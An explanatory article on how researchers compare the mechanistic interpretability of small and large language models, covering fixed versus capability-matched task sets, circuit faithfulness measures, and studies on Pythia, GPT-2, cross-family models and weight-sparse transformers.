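# Fixed or capability-matched tasks in comparing the interpretability of small and large models

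## The two ways of choosing tasks and what each one measures

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a neural network computes its outputs by examining the numbers and operations inside it. Their most thorough explanations cover fairly small networks. The networks that companies deploy are many times larger, and researchers want to know whether networks become harder to explain as they grow. Nobody can explain everything a network does at once, so they compare small and large networks on particular tasks. They can give every network the same tasks, or give each network tasks near the limit of its ability, which means harder tasks for larger networks. This choice can determine whether the larger of two networks looks harder or easier to explain.

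The standard assumption, according to Venkatesh (2026) in *Architecture, Not Scale*, is that larger models are harder to interpret, though researchers have rarely tested this under controlled conditions. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention, one of the main components of language models, gives some reasons for it. A larger network has more parts, which can combine in many more ways. Each piece of its output may depend a little on very many parts, so no small set of them explains it. It may also have more superposition, which Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define as storing more features (units of what a network represents, such as a concept) than the network has neurons, by encoding them in overlapping combinations of neurons. These reasons are mostly hypotheses, and there is some evidence against the assumption. *Scaling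 Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that all four of its interpretability metrics improved across three orders of magnitude of computing power, but its models had a special module for human-readable concepts, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary models.

### Circuits, ablation and faithfulness

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its "size" nearly always means the number of parameters. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied the Pythia family in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. Pythia models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text, so researchers often use them to study scale.

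Almost all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer holds several attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads mostly move information from one position in the text to another; MLPs transform the information at a single position and often supply stored facts. Every part reads from a running total, the residual stream, and adds its own output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the total after layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out a normalisation step:

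$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the encoded input. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can remove one part's contribution and see how the result changes, which is called ablation. The researcher may replace the part's output with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with the output that the same part produced on a different input (resampling ablation). More generally, copying an internal value from one run of the model into another is called activation patching. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, distinguish two effects that patching can measure. Suppose head A feeds head B, and both feed the output. Replacing A's output everywhere gives A's total effect, including whatever passes through B. Replacing only the copy that goes straight to the output gives A's direct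 effect.

In this line of work, a task is a set of inputs with expected outputs and a metric. The best-known example is indirect object identification. The model gets "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct continuation is "Mary". The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

A circuit is the smallest part of the network that is enough to reproduce the network's behaviour on such a task, and faithfulness is the test of whether it is enough. The researcher runs the normal prompt but feeds everything outside the circuit with values from a corrupted prompt, in which Mary gives the drink and "John" is the right answer. If the model still outputs "Mary", the circuit is faithful. As a number:

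$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{M(\text{circuit intact, the rest corrupted})}{M(\text{full model})}$$

where $M$ is the average of the metric over the task's inputs. If the full model's logit difference is 4.0 and the circuit alone achieves 3.4, faithfulness is 85%. Tigges and colleagues search for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80%. Barez and colleagues call this ratio sufficiency and pair it with necessity, the share of performance that disappears when the researcher ablates the circuit and leaves the rest running.

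Barez and colleagues point out that researchers in this tradition define a capability as a dataset of queries that exercise it. A circuit is therefore specific to both a model and a dataset, and it may change when the dataset does, even if the model stays the same. This dependence on the dataset causes most of the problems in comparing models of different sizes.

Faithfulness shows that a circuit is the right one, but not that anyone can understand it. To measure how understandable a circuit is, studies usually count its parts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) finds minimal circuits for a set of simple tasks, averages their sizes, and treats smaller circuits as more disentangled. Venkatesh counts how many attention heads one must ablate, starting with the most important, before the model loses 80% of its performance. The reasoning is that describing every part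 and connection takes less work for ten parts than for a thousand.

It is a rough proxy that can go wrong in several ways. The two counts just mentioned measure different things. If a model contains spare copies of a mechanism, one copy may be a small and perfectly faithful circuit, yet a researcher has to knock out all of them to break the behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists such backup behaviour among the things that circuit-finding algorithms handle badly. It also cites a finding that a circuit can match a model's average behaviour on a task but match its behaviour on individual inputs poorly. Raw counts and shares can also give different comparisons. Pythia-160M has 144 attention heads and Pythia-6.9B has 1,024, so a ten-head circuit is 7% of the heads in the first and 1% in the second, and it is not obvious whether the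 count or the share should determine if the two models are "equally interpretable". A short list of parts may also contain parts that nobody can explain. Lieberum and colleagues located the final stage of a circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model but could only partly explain what its key heads respond to.

### The same tasks for every model

A fixed-task comparison gives models of different sizes the same tasks or test items and records how the measure changes with size. Tigges and colleagues did this, choosing tasks that were feasible even for their smaller models.

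Circuit research follows a competence gate, meaning that researchers analyse a model on a task only if it performs the task above some threshold. Sharkey and colleagues describe choosing a task the model can perform as the first step of circuit discovery. Researchers get the shared set by applying the gate to each item and keeping only the items that every model in the comparison gets right.

Giving every model the same tasks makes the comparison a controlled experiment in which only the model changes. This matters because some tasks have more compact circuits than others, whatever the model. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) found more compact circuits for algorithmic tasks than for natural-language tasks, though it presents the pattern as tentative. If a study examined a small model on modular arithmetic and a large one on prose, the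 large model's circuits might be bigger because of the task rather than the model's size. Venkatesh controls for the difficulty of facts by including a condition restricted to those that all models in a family recall.

Critics reply that the control is too restrictive. Sharkey and colleagues call the problem "Streetlight Interpretability", after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. They argue that researchers picked the tasks studied so far because they are easy to define and analyse, so success on them gives a misleading impression of how hard an arbitrary behaviour would be to explain. Attempts to explain arbitrary behaviours have gone less well. Tigges and colleagues concede much of this about their own results. They say that tasks small models cannot solve may allow a wider range of algorithms, and they think it very possible that such tasks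 would show different trends. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) makes the same complaint about practical applications, because most successful explanations concern narrow tasks with fixed inputs, while the failures of AI agents build up over long sequences of actions.

The weakest model in the comparison limits how difficult the shared tasks can be. A researcher who wants a clear trend will want a wide range of model sizes, but each smaller model added removes more of the difficult tasks.

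### Tasks matched to each model

In a capability-matched comparison, the tasks vary with model size according to what each model can do. People use the term in at least three senses, which have different strengths.

*Large-only tasks* are tasks that the larger models in a family can do and the smaller ones cannot. Lieberum and colleagues studied how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question, and they chose this task because the 7-billion-parameter version could not do it. If large models are worth worrying about, it is for the things only they can do, so an interpretability method needs to work on those things. However, a task that only large models can do is not necessarily difficult. Lieberum and colleagues say the ability probably appears late because multiple-choice questions are rare in training data, not because the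 task is inherently hard to learn.

*Equal-score tasks* are different tasks for each model, chosen so that every model gets the same score, say 60%. This holds difficulty constant relative to ability. On a fixed task, the small model may be at its limit while the large one has ability to spare, and their mechanisms might look different for that reason alone. The weakness of equal-score tasks is that models can reach the same average in very different ways. One model may solve six items in ten cleanly, while another does slightly better than chance on all of them and may have no tidy mechanism to find. Nearly all the models that Tigges and colleagues tested ended up performing about equally well on their four tasks, but this is still a fixed-task comparison because every model was given the same tasks.

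*Own sets* are the items that a given model gets right, whether or not the others do. Venkatesh's per-model condition uses own sets, testing every model on the same pool of facts and keeping the ones each model recalls. Every item passes the competence gate by construction, every model gets a score, and the harder items that only the large models get right stay in the comparison. The drawback is that a large model's own set differs from a small model's and usually contains harder items.

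The general objection to all three is that when the tasks change along with the models, the study no longer isolates the effect of model size. If a large model's circuits on hard tasks are bigger than a small model's circuits on easy tasks, we can't tell from those two measurements alone whether the model, the tasks or both caused the difference.

### Splitting a difference into size and task

This objection can be answered, at least when each model has its own task set, because a study that also measures each model on the shared set can separate the two causes. The split is only arithmetic, adding and subtracting the same terms, and not an empirical finding.

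Let $M(\text{model}, \text{set})$ be whatever measure the study uses, for instance the number of heads in the circuit. Let $S$ be the small model and $L$ the large one, $C$ the shared set, and $O_S$ and $O_L$ the two own sets. The size effect is the difference between the models on the shared set, $M(L,C) - M(S,C)$. The task-set effect is the difference, within one model, between its own set and the shared set: $M(L,O_L) - M(L,C)$ for the large model and $M(S,O_S) - M(S,C)$ for the small one. Take the change between own sets, $M(L,O_L) - M(S,O_S)$, then add and subtract both $M(L,C)$ and $M(S,C)$. Regrouping gives

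$$\begin{aligned} M(L,O_L) - M(S,O_S) ={}& [M(L,C) - M(S,C)] \\ &+ [M(L,O_L) - M(L,C)] \\ &- [M(S,O_S) - M(S,C)] \end{aligned}$$

or, in words:

**change between own sets = size effect + task-set effect in the large model − task-set effect in the small model.**

In an invented example, the small model's circuit has 20 heads on the shared set and 22 on its own set, and the large model's has 30 and 70. The own-set circuits differ by 48 heads, which is the size effect of 10, plus the 40 heads the large model gains on its own set, minus the 2 the small model gains on its own. Someone who saw only the own-set figures would report that circuits more than tripled with size, although they grew by half on identical tasks. If the large model's own-set circuit had 15 heads instead of 70, the difference would be −7, which is 10 − 15 − 2. The large model would then look easier to explain, although its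 circuit is still the larger one on identical tasks. Such a reversal occurs between two of the Pythia models in Venkatesh's factual-recall data, where the number of heads falls from 36 to 4 on own sets and rises from 50 to 93 on the shared set.

The identity is exact but limited as an explanation. The size effect holds only for the shared set. The large model's task-set effect combines the difficulty of the extra items with any effect that size has on how the model handles those items in particular. Separating the two would require a small model that also gets the extra items right, which by definition does not exist.

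When the measure is an average over items, the shared items dilute the effect of the new ones, because each model's own set contains the shared set. In the first example, the average was 30 heads on the shared set and 70 on the large model's own set. If half of the own set is new, the new items must average 110 heads. If only a tenth were new, and those items also averaged 110 heads, the own-set average would rise only from 30 to 38. A small task-set effect can therefore mean either that the harder items are no more opaque or that there are few of them. A study should report how many items each set contains.

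When only the large model can perform a task, the size effect cannot be computed, because the small model has no mechanism for the task to measure. The small model's value is missing, not zero or "infinitely uninterpretable". Computing a faithfulness ratio for it anyway can give a meaningless result. Suppose the full small model has a logit difference of 0.02, which is noise, and a random handful of heads gives 0.03. Those heads would then score as 150% faithful to a behaviour that does not exist. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that a related patching score can go far above 1 or below 0 when its denominator is close to zero. Tigges and colleagues treat circuits from early in training, when task performance is still poor, as generally not meaningful, and they left the smallest Pythia model out of their analysis of the name-tracking algorithm because it never learns the task.

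A task that only the large model can do lets researchers compare that model's new ability with the older ones it shares with smaller models. This comparison is informative, but it doesn't show how model size affects interpretability.

### Which question each design answers

Some of the disagreement about scale arises because the question "Do larger models get harder to interpret?" can mean at least three things.

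Researchers may want to know whether size alone makes a given mechanism harder to interpret. A shared set of tasks is right for this question, and the size effect answers it if both models have the same mechanism. But a shared task only ensures that both models produce the right output. If the large model uses a different algorithm, the size effect will include the change of algorithm. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott distinguishes several ways in which circuits in two models might correspond. Knocking them out may have the same effect on behaviour, or they may appear at similar points in training, sit at similar depths, have matching internal connections, or have similar weights. Trott avoided much of the problem by studying a very simple mechanism, heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, confident that even very small models would have something like it.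 Choosing a mechanism this way favours those that are easy to find, but it is defensible here.

The question can also be whether a model's newest behaviour is more opaque than the behaviour that came before. Comparing tasks only the large model can do with tasks both models can do, all within the large model, answers this directly without having to interpret a small model. Giving models of several sizes their own task sets can then show whether the gap widens from one size to the next. For anyone concerned with the next generation of models, this is probably the most important question, and fixed tasks cannot answer it.

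The last thing a comparison might measure is how much of a model's whole behaviour people can explain. Neither design measures this unless its tasks are a fair sample of that behaviour, and tasks from the interpretability literature are not. Capability-matched sets come closer when they are drawn from a broad pool of items, but they leave out everything the model gets wrong, which is often the behaviour people most want explained. How much coverage is enough depends on the purpose. Sharkey and colleagues note that monitoring a model for a single kind of behaviour may require understanding only a narrow range of tasks, while a formal proof of safety could require understanding the whole distribution.

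### Olah's curve and the valley

Many people approach these comparisons with the picture described in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019). The post is Evan Hubinger's own interpretation of the beliefs of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. It describes a graph by Olah that plots interpretability against model strength, meaning capability rather than parameter count. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to interpret. Somewhat stronger models are hard to interpret because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. This dip became known as the "valley of confused abstractions". Beyond it, concepts get crisper as models improve, up to roughly human-level performance, after which they may stay crisp but become alien to people. The post's example is that the image recognition network InceptionV1 is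 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet.

Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubts that the diagram holds for language models. In an exchange published in *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, he points out that single-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, whereas tiny image models turned out to be very hard to interpret. The post's writer wondered whether today's language models are still in the valley, and Nanda answered that the diagram probably differs between language and image models.

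Olah replied in the comments that people shouldn't take the graph too seriously. He had made it for a talk in about 2017 to express a vague intuition, though he did think there was some real trend behind it. He had observed that a network that classifies handwritten digits is easy to understand with no hidden layer and very hard with one. Larger networks for digits or small pictures are perhaps slightly easier than that, AlexNet is noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 is easier still. He called these observations qualitative and unsystematic, and offered several possible explanations. The original one was that weak models cannot express the true concepts. Another was superposition, which he suspects is the main cause in language models. The trend might also be a quirk of vision models.

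As the networks in Olah's list get stronger, the images they are trained on also change, from handwritten digits to the varied photographs of ImageNet. Olah suggests that the ImageNet networks may be more readable because their dataset is harder and leaves less room for overfitting, or memorising quirks of the training examples. So most of the evidence for the far side of the valley comes from a comparison in which the task got harder as the model got stronger, and only the step from AlexNet to InceptionV1 keeps the data the same.

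Nanda's counterexample has the opposite problem. A one-layer transformer is easy to explain partly because it does so little. One commenter on the post suggested that Olah's shape might return if the vertical axis showed "total interpretable capabilities", the amount of what a model does that people can explain, instead of how easy the model is to explain. Another pointed out that this amount could rise with capability even while the explainable share of what the model does fell towards zero. For a one-layer transformer, the share would be close to 100% even though the amount would be close to zero.

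## Four simple tasks across the Pythia models

The clearest fixed-task comparison is by Tigges and colleagues, who studied the Pythia models. Their main question was about training. Most circuit research examines a model only at the end of its initial training, but companies often keep training the models they deploy, so a circuit might describe the model only at that point. Pythia suits this question because its developers saved each model at 154 points, called checkpoints, as it trained on 300 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues gave every model the same four tasks, so their experiments also compared models of different sizes.

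### The tasks

| Task | Prompt | The model should prefer | Corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | "Mary" over "John" | The same sentence, but Mary gives the drink |
| Gendered pronoun | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | "he" over "she" | The same sentence with "Mary" in place of "Paul" |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | Any two digits above 32 | The same sentence, but the start year ends in 01 |
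| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | "are" over "is" | The key on the cabinet |

Each corrupted prompt pushes the model away from the right answer, and the circuit search depends on that contrast. The datasets are small, with 70 prompts each for the first two tasks and 200 each for the others. The name and pronoun tasks have one right and one wrong answer, so the metric is the difference between two logits. The other two tasks accept several right answers, so the metric adds up probabilities instead. For the greater-than prompt above it is

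$$\sum_{y=33}^{99} p(y) - \sum_{y=00}^{32} p(y)$$

which is close to 1 if the model puts nearly all its probability on valid years.

Tigges and colleagues wanted tasks that even the smaller models could do. They also chose these four because earlier studies of them in other models gave clues about what to look for. The second reason is sensible, but it favours tasks already explained in small models. Much of the earlier circuit work on names, pronouns and years used GPT-2 Small, which is roughly the size of Pythia-160M, and tasks like these became standard partly because researchers had managed to explain a small model's behaviour on them.

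All the models except the smallest ended training at about the same score on each task, so a larger model's circuit can't be bigger merely because the model does the task better. Tigges and colleagues also tested the models on four harder sets of multiple-choice questions, including science exams, but they only tracked how accuracy rose during training and did not look for circuits.

### How the search finds a circuit

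The search treats the model as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and MLPs, and whose edges connect one part's output to a later part's input. The direct way to find the important edges is to corrupt them one at a time and measure how much the score drops. Larger models need more runs, which made this too slow for 154 checkpoints in each of several models.

Tigges and colleagues used a faster approximation called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. It takes a fixed number of passes through the model, whatever the model's size. The researcher runs the normal and the corrupted prompt and records what every part outputs on each. For an edge from part $u$ to part $v$, the score estimates how much the loss (the measure of error) would change if $v$ received $u$'s corrupted output:

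$$\text{score}(u \to v) \approx (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} g_v^{(k)}$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the normal prompt and $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted one. The gradient $g_v^{(k)}$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the input to $v$, measured at the $k$-th of $m$ steps from the corrupted prompt to the normal one. The method averages over several steps because a single gradient is accurate only for small changes, and swapping prompts is a large change.

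The next stage ranks the edges by the absolute value of their scores, then uses binary search to look for the smallest $n$ for which the top $n$ edges form a circuit that is at least 80% faithful. The search range runs from one edge to 5% of all the edges in the model.

The result is the smallest circuit along one particular ranking, so a different set of fewer edges might work as well. It may also leave out parts that matter, and Tigges and colleagues say that nobody has a definitive way to check. The search minimises edges while the study reports nodes, which matters more for comparing model sizes. Two hundred edges might join 30 nodes or 90, and a large model has more nodes for them to spread over.

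The circuit search covered the models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Tigges and colleagues left out the 6.9-billion and 12-billion models because of the compute required, so they have no evidence about circuits in the largest models they tested on the tasks.

### The same algorithm, with more heads

For indirect object identification, Tigges and colleagues supplemented the automatic search by working out by hand what the heads in Pythia-160M do. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it, detect that "John" has appeared twice. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for the subject, John) pass this information to the name-mover heads, which then attend to the other name and copy it to the output. Copy suppression heads help by lowering the score of the repeated name.

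They then checked whether the other models work the same way. For each step they ablated the heads of the expected type and divided the effect by that of ablating every head that could influence the step. A score of 100% would mean that those heads account for the whole effect. In the four sizes from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. The scores stayed stable through training once the circuit had formed, even though individual heads stopped performing their function and others replaced them. The main difference between sizes is that the larger models, unlike Pythia-160M, also use duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the same token. Name-mover heads appear after 2 to 8 billion tokens whatever the model's size.

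This is the optimistic result, since someone who explained the small model would have most of the explanation for a model more than 17 times larger. Some caution is warranted because a score of 50% leaves half of a step to heads that nobody has classified. The test is also lenient for the earliest heads in the chain, which need only above-average scores for induction or spotting duplicates. Tigges and colleagues tested the stability of the algorithm for only one of the four tasks. They also describe the general behaviour of MLPs as poorly understood, and MLPs do most of the computation in the pronoun and agreement tasks.

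The pessimistic result comes from node counts, which Tigges and colleagues averaged over all checkpoints for each circuit and correlated with model size. The correlation was 0.72 for both indirect object identification and subject-verb agreement, 0.9 for greater-than and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. They interpret this to mean that in larger models more heads take on the same role, rather than heads taking on more specialised roles.

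These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. They appear to rest on five model sizes, and with five points a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to pass the usual 5% significance test. Only the correlation for the greater-than task does. All four correlations come from the same five models, so they aren't independent. A correlation also doesn't show how much circuits grow with model size, so 0.72 could describe growth of a quarter or growth of tenfold.

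Despite the competence gate, the node counts include Pythia-70M, so the low end of the trend for indirect object identification is a circuit from a model that never learns the task. The averages also include checkpoints from before the models learned the tasks, but these make up less than a tenth of the total and probably matter little.

Even so, the growth is probably real. Venkatesh later found that Pythia's induction circuit also spreads across more heads in larger models, although factual recall in another family, Qwen2.5, depends on very few heads at every size. It isn't obvious why a model with more capacity would use more heads for an easy task. Experiments that planted tasks of known frequency in OLMo models are relevant to one possible reason.

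Both results can be true, and how much the growth matters depends on what an explanation has to contain. If twelve heads all copy the right name, saying so takes hardly more words than it would for four. But someone has to check that all twelve do it, and heads that look alike on 70 templated sentences may behave differently from one another on ordinary text. Tigges and colleagues note that nobody has yet described how name-mover heads behave on text in general.

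### Count or share

The pessimistic result also changes if circuit size is measured as a share of the model's heads instead of a count. Tigges and colleagues draw the finished Pythia-160M circuit for indirect object identification with 14 heads in seven roles, about 10% of the model's 144 heads. Pythia-2.8B has 1,024 heads, according to *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), so its circuit would need about 100 to have the same share. If it had 50, the count would have more than tripled while the share fell by half. The mechanism would then look more spread out by count but more concentrated by share.

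The count better measures how much work an explanation takes. The share indicates how much of the model a researcher can ignore for this task, which matters for finding the circuit. The number of distinct roles is arguably closer to what people mean by understanding, and by that measure the circuit hardly changed, since the only clear difference was the duplicate-token heads.

None of these measures works well for MLPs. The search counts each layer's MLP as a single node however many neurons it contains. MLPs get wider as models grow, so ten MLPs count as ten nodes in both a small and a large model, even though the larger ones contain far more to explain. The pronoun and agreement tasks rely mostly on MLPs, so the reported growth for them may understate the actual growth.

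The search left out two models, including Pythia-6.9B, which would have made a useful comparison with Pythia-2.8B. Both have 1,024 heads, so the number of heads in the circuit and their share of the total would have to rise or fall together. If the circuit had more heads in the larger model, the increase could not come simply from having more heads available.

### Another fixed task, across model families

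Tigges and colleagues could not tell whether their results were specific to Pythia, whose models share an architecture and a training recipe. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, from the student workshop of the 2026 ACL conference, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues keep the task fixed and vary the model family. They gave six models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" and compared the logits of "Yes" and "No". All six models answered at least 98% of 1,000 random questions correctly.

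To find the heads that matter, they used activation patching, with a corrupted prompt that swaps the two numbers and so reverses the answer. A score of 0 means that patching in a head's original output changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the original answer. The three highest-scoring heads in each model were:

| Model | Highest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
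| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the four Qwen models share one structure, in which one or two heads in a middle or late layer produce a "greater than" signal that later layers use. They found no heads that stood out as sharply in Llama and Gemma, and they think the computation in those models is spread across many heads.

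The scores support this for Gemma, where no head stands out, but not for Llama, whose best head scores more than twice as high as its second. That gap is bigger than in Qwen2.5-7B, which the study counts as localised. The case for Llama depends on a different test, principal component analysis, which reduces each internal state to the few directions along which the states vary most. In the Qwen models, "yes" and "no" prompts are mixed together on those directions before the key layer and separate after it, so the heads there seem to create the signal. In Llama and Gemma, the prompts separate before the best head's layer, so that head seems to pass on an existing signal. This is reasonable evidence, but a signal can be present without showing up on the two main directions, so the Qwen heads may be creating less of it than they appear to.

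The design also can't separate the effect of family from that of size, because the two models from other families are the two largest. The Gemma result is consistent both with mechanisms spreading out with scale and with family mattering more than size. The task also differs slightly across families, since Llama splits a four-digit number into fewer tokens than Qwen does. Comparing several sizes within each family would be more informative than adding more families at one size each.

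### A harder task in a larger model

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, changed both the task and the model. They asked whether the circuit that earlier researchers had found for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small also explains a different task, Colored Objects. In this task, the model reads that there is a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, for example, and has to give the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 Small does this poorly, so they used the larger GPT-2 Medium.

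Before changing the task, they repeated indirect object identification on GPT-2 Medium. The study therefore covers three of the four combinations of two models and two tasks, which makes it more useful for questions about scale. The fourth is missing because GPT-2 Small fails the competence gate on Colored Objects. On indirect object identification, the two models have the same circuit with small differences. In GPT-2 Small, heads called negative movers attend to all the names and lower the score of the right one, which hurts performance. The negative mover in GPT-2 Medium attends only to the repeated name and lowers its score, which helps.

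With the model fixed, 25 of the 32 heads (78%) that are important for either task are important for both. In both tasks the model detects a repeated word and then uses mover heads to copy the answer. The middle step differs: for names, inhibition heads steer the movers away from the wrong name, while for colours, "content gatherer" heads pass them information about which object the question is about.

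Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects because it seemed to need a similar strategy. Other tasks in the same model overlap much less. Only three of the 18 components in the greater-than circuit also belong to the circuit for indirect object identification. The circuits for two tasks in one model can therefore differ far more than the circuits for one task in GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, so changing the task and the model at the same time is risky.

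GPT-2 Medium itself barely passes the gate. It gets 49.6% of the colour questions right, and since it always names one of the three listed colours, guessing would get 33%. If it solved some questions and guessed evenly on the rest, it would have solved about a quarter of all the questions, and about half of its correct answers would be luck. The Colored Objects circuit therefore describes a mechanism that often fails.

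On the colour task, GPT-2 Medium's inhibition heads are active but spread their attention over all the colours, so they give no useful signal. When Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% with no new mistakes, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit for names. The intervention needs the right answer in advance, so it isn't a way to improve the model, but it shows that the later part of the circuit works on the harder task when it gets the right input. They speculate that the information about which object matters arrives too late in GPT-2 Medium for the inhibition heads to use, and that a deeper network might not have this problem. If so, a model working at the limit of its ability could have a messier mechanism than a larger model that does the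 same task easily.

They also took a preliminary look at the two larger GPT-2 models, comparing the ten most important heads for each task. Five of the ten were shared between the tasks in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. The sequence of 78%, 50% and zero is not clear evidence that overlap declines with scale, because the first figure covers every stage of the circuit and the others cover only the heads that write directly to the output. Ten heads are also a smaller share of a larger model, less than 1% of the heads in GPT-2 XL, and if many heads do nearly the same job, which ten rank highest may be close to arbitrary. The heads' roles differed less between tasks than the lists of top heads did. Four of the top heads for names in GPT-2 XL act as mover heads on both tasks, and a fifth acts as a negative mover on both.

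## Twenty small Python tasks in weight-sparse models

In ordinary models such as Pythia, circuits for easy tasks get bigger as the models grow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported the opposite for models they had trained to be easy to interpret. They write in the abstract that scaling model size "improves the capability-interpretability frontier". The result depends on an unusual training method and twenty very easy tasks, so it is limited evidence that larger models can be easier to explain.

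### Training with most weights at zero

A weight is a parameter that sets how strongly one part of a network affects another. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost no weight is exactly zero, so each neuron reads from and writes to every channel of the residual stream (the channels are the numbers that make up the model's running total). Gao and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

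Weight sparsity leaves each neuron with only a few connections, which is meant to stop it from spreading a concept across many channels, so that each concept ends up in one place. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar capability, and they don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way.

The researchers also made the training text easier than real code. OpenAI's own language models generated it, and 10 billion of its 35 billion tokens are especially simple, repetitive Python. Some of the smaller experiments used only that part.

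### The tasks and the measure

Gao and colleagues wrote twenty tasks by hand. In each one, the model sees some Python code and has to choose between two possible next tokens. These five are typical:

| What the model has to work out | The two options |
|---|---|
| Whether a string opened with a single or a double quote | The matching closing quote, or the other one |
| Whether a loop is a "for" loop or a "while" loop | "in" or a colon |
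| Whether a list is flat or nested | One closing bracket or two |
| Whether a variable holds a set or a string | ".add" or "+=" |
| Whether a program will read or write a file, judging by the file's name | "r" or "w" |

For each task, they prune the model to the smallest circuit they can find that still does the task. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or one read from or write to a residual channel, which is much finer than the whole heads and MLPs that Tigges and colleagues counted. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The search learns which nodes to keep by trading off task error against the number of nodes, and it freezes the rest at their average activation over the training text.

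Pruning stops when the circuit just reaches a loss of 0.15 on the task. The loss here is cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the right token. A loss of 0.15 means that the right token typically gets a probability of about 86%, while guessing between two options gives a loss of 0.69. The interpretability score of a model is then the geometric mean of the number of edges $E_t$ in its twenty circuits:

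$$\text{score} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{20} E_t\right)^{1/20}$$

A geometric mean keeps one huge circuit from dominating the score, which is sensible when circuits differ so much in size. It also hides large increases in circuit size on the hardest tasks. If nineteen circuits stayed the same size and the twentieth grew tenfold, the score would rise by only 12%.

### The quote circuit

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on attention, in which a head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token and copies a value from the tokens whose keys match.

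In the first layer, one neuron becomes positive on any opening quote, and a second becomes positive on a double quote and negative on a single one. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so it attends to the opening quote. It uses the second neuron's signal as its value, so it copies the type of quote to the end of the string, where a positive value favours a double quote and a negative value a single one. The query is nearly constant, so it needs no explanation.

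This fully explains the behaviour on the task, and a programmer could write the same rule in one line of code. Gao and colleagues explained only two other circuits by hand. They chose all three from a set of easy tasks because the circuits looked simple, and they spent about a researcher-day on each.

Even these three vary a lot. The four main components of the quote circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which the circuit uses, and Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand it without knowing the task in advance. The circuit for nested lists averages a "bracket detector" signal over the preceding text and applies a threshold. After simplifying it somewhat by hand, Gao and colleagues draw it with 7 nodes and 4 edges, fewer than the quote circuit has, so edge counts would rank it as the simpler of the two. But its channels have 283 connections to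 the rest of the network, the parts left out of the drawing have another 1,217, and they think it would be hard to trace without data from the task.

The explanation of that circuit was still good enough to predict a failure. If the signal is an average, a very long list should dilute it, and the full model does start closing long nested lists with only one bracket. Dense models of similar ability make the same mistake.

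### Sixteen times fewer edges

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense model of similar pretraining loss, which is the average error at predicting the next token across the training text. The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges, and this ratio was roughly the same at every target loss they set. Deleting the circuits badly damaged performance on the tasks, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

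Some of that gap may come from counting edges. Ten neurons that each read the same ten channels have 100 edges. If each reads only two of the channels, they have 20 edges but the same number of nodes. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, deleted 70% or 90% of the weights in trained image classifiers. The resulting circuits had about a third and a ninth as many weights as the original model's, but slightly more nodes. Deleting weights after training is much milder than training with only one weight in 1,000 nonzero, so the finding only shows that edge counts can fall without circuits getting simpler.

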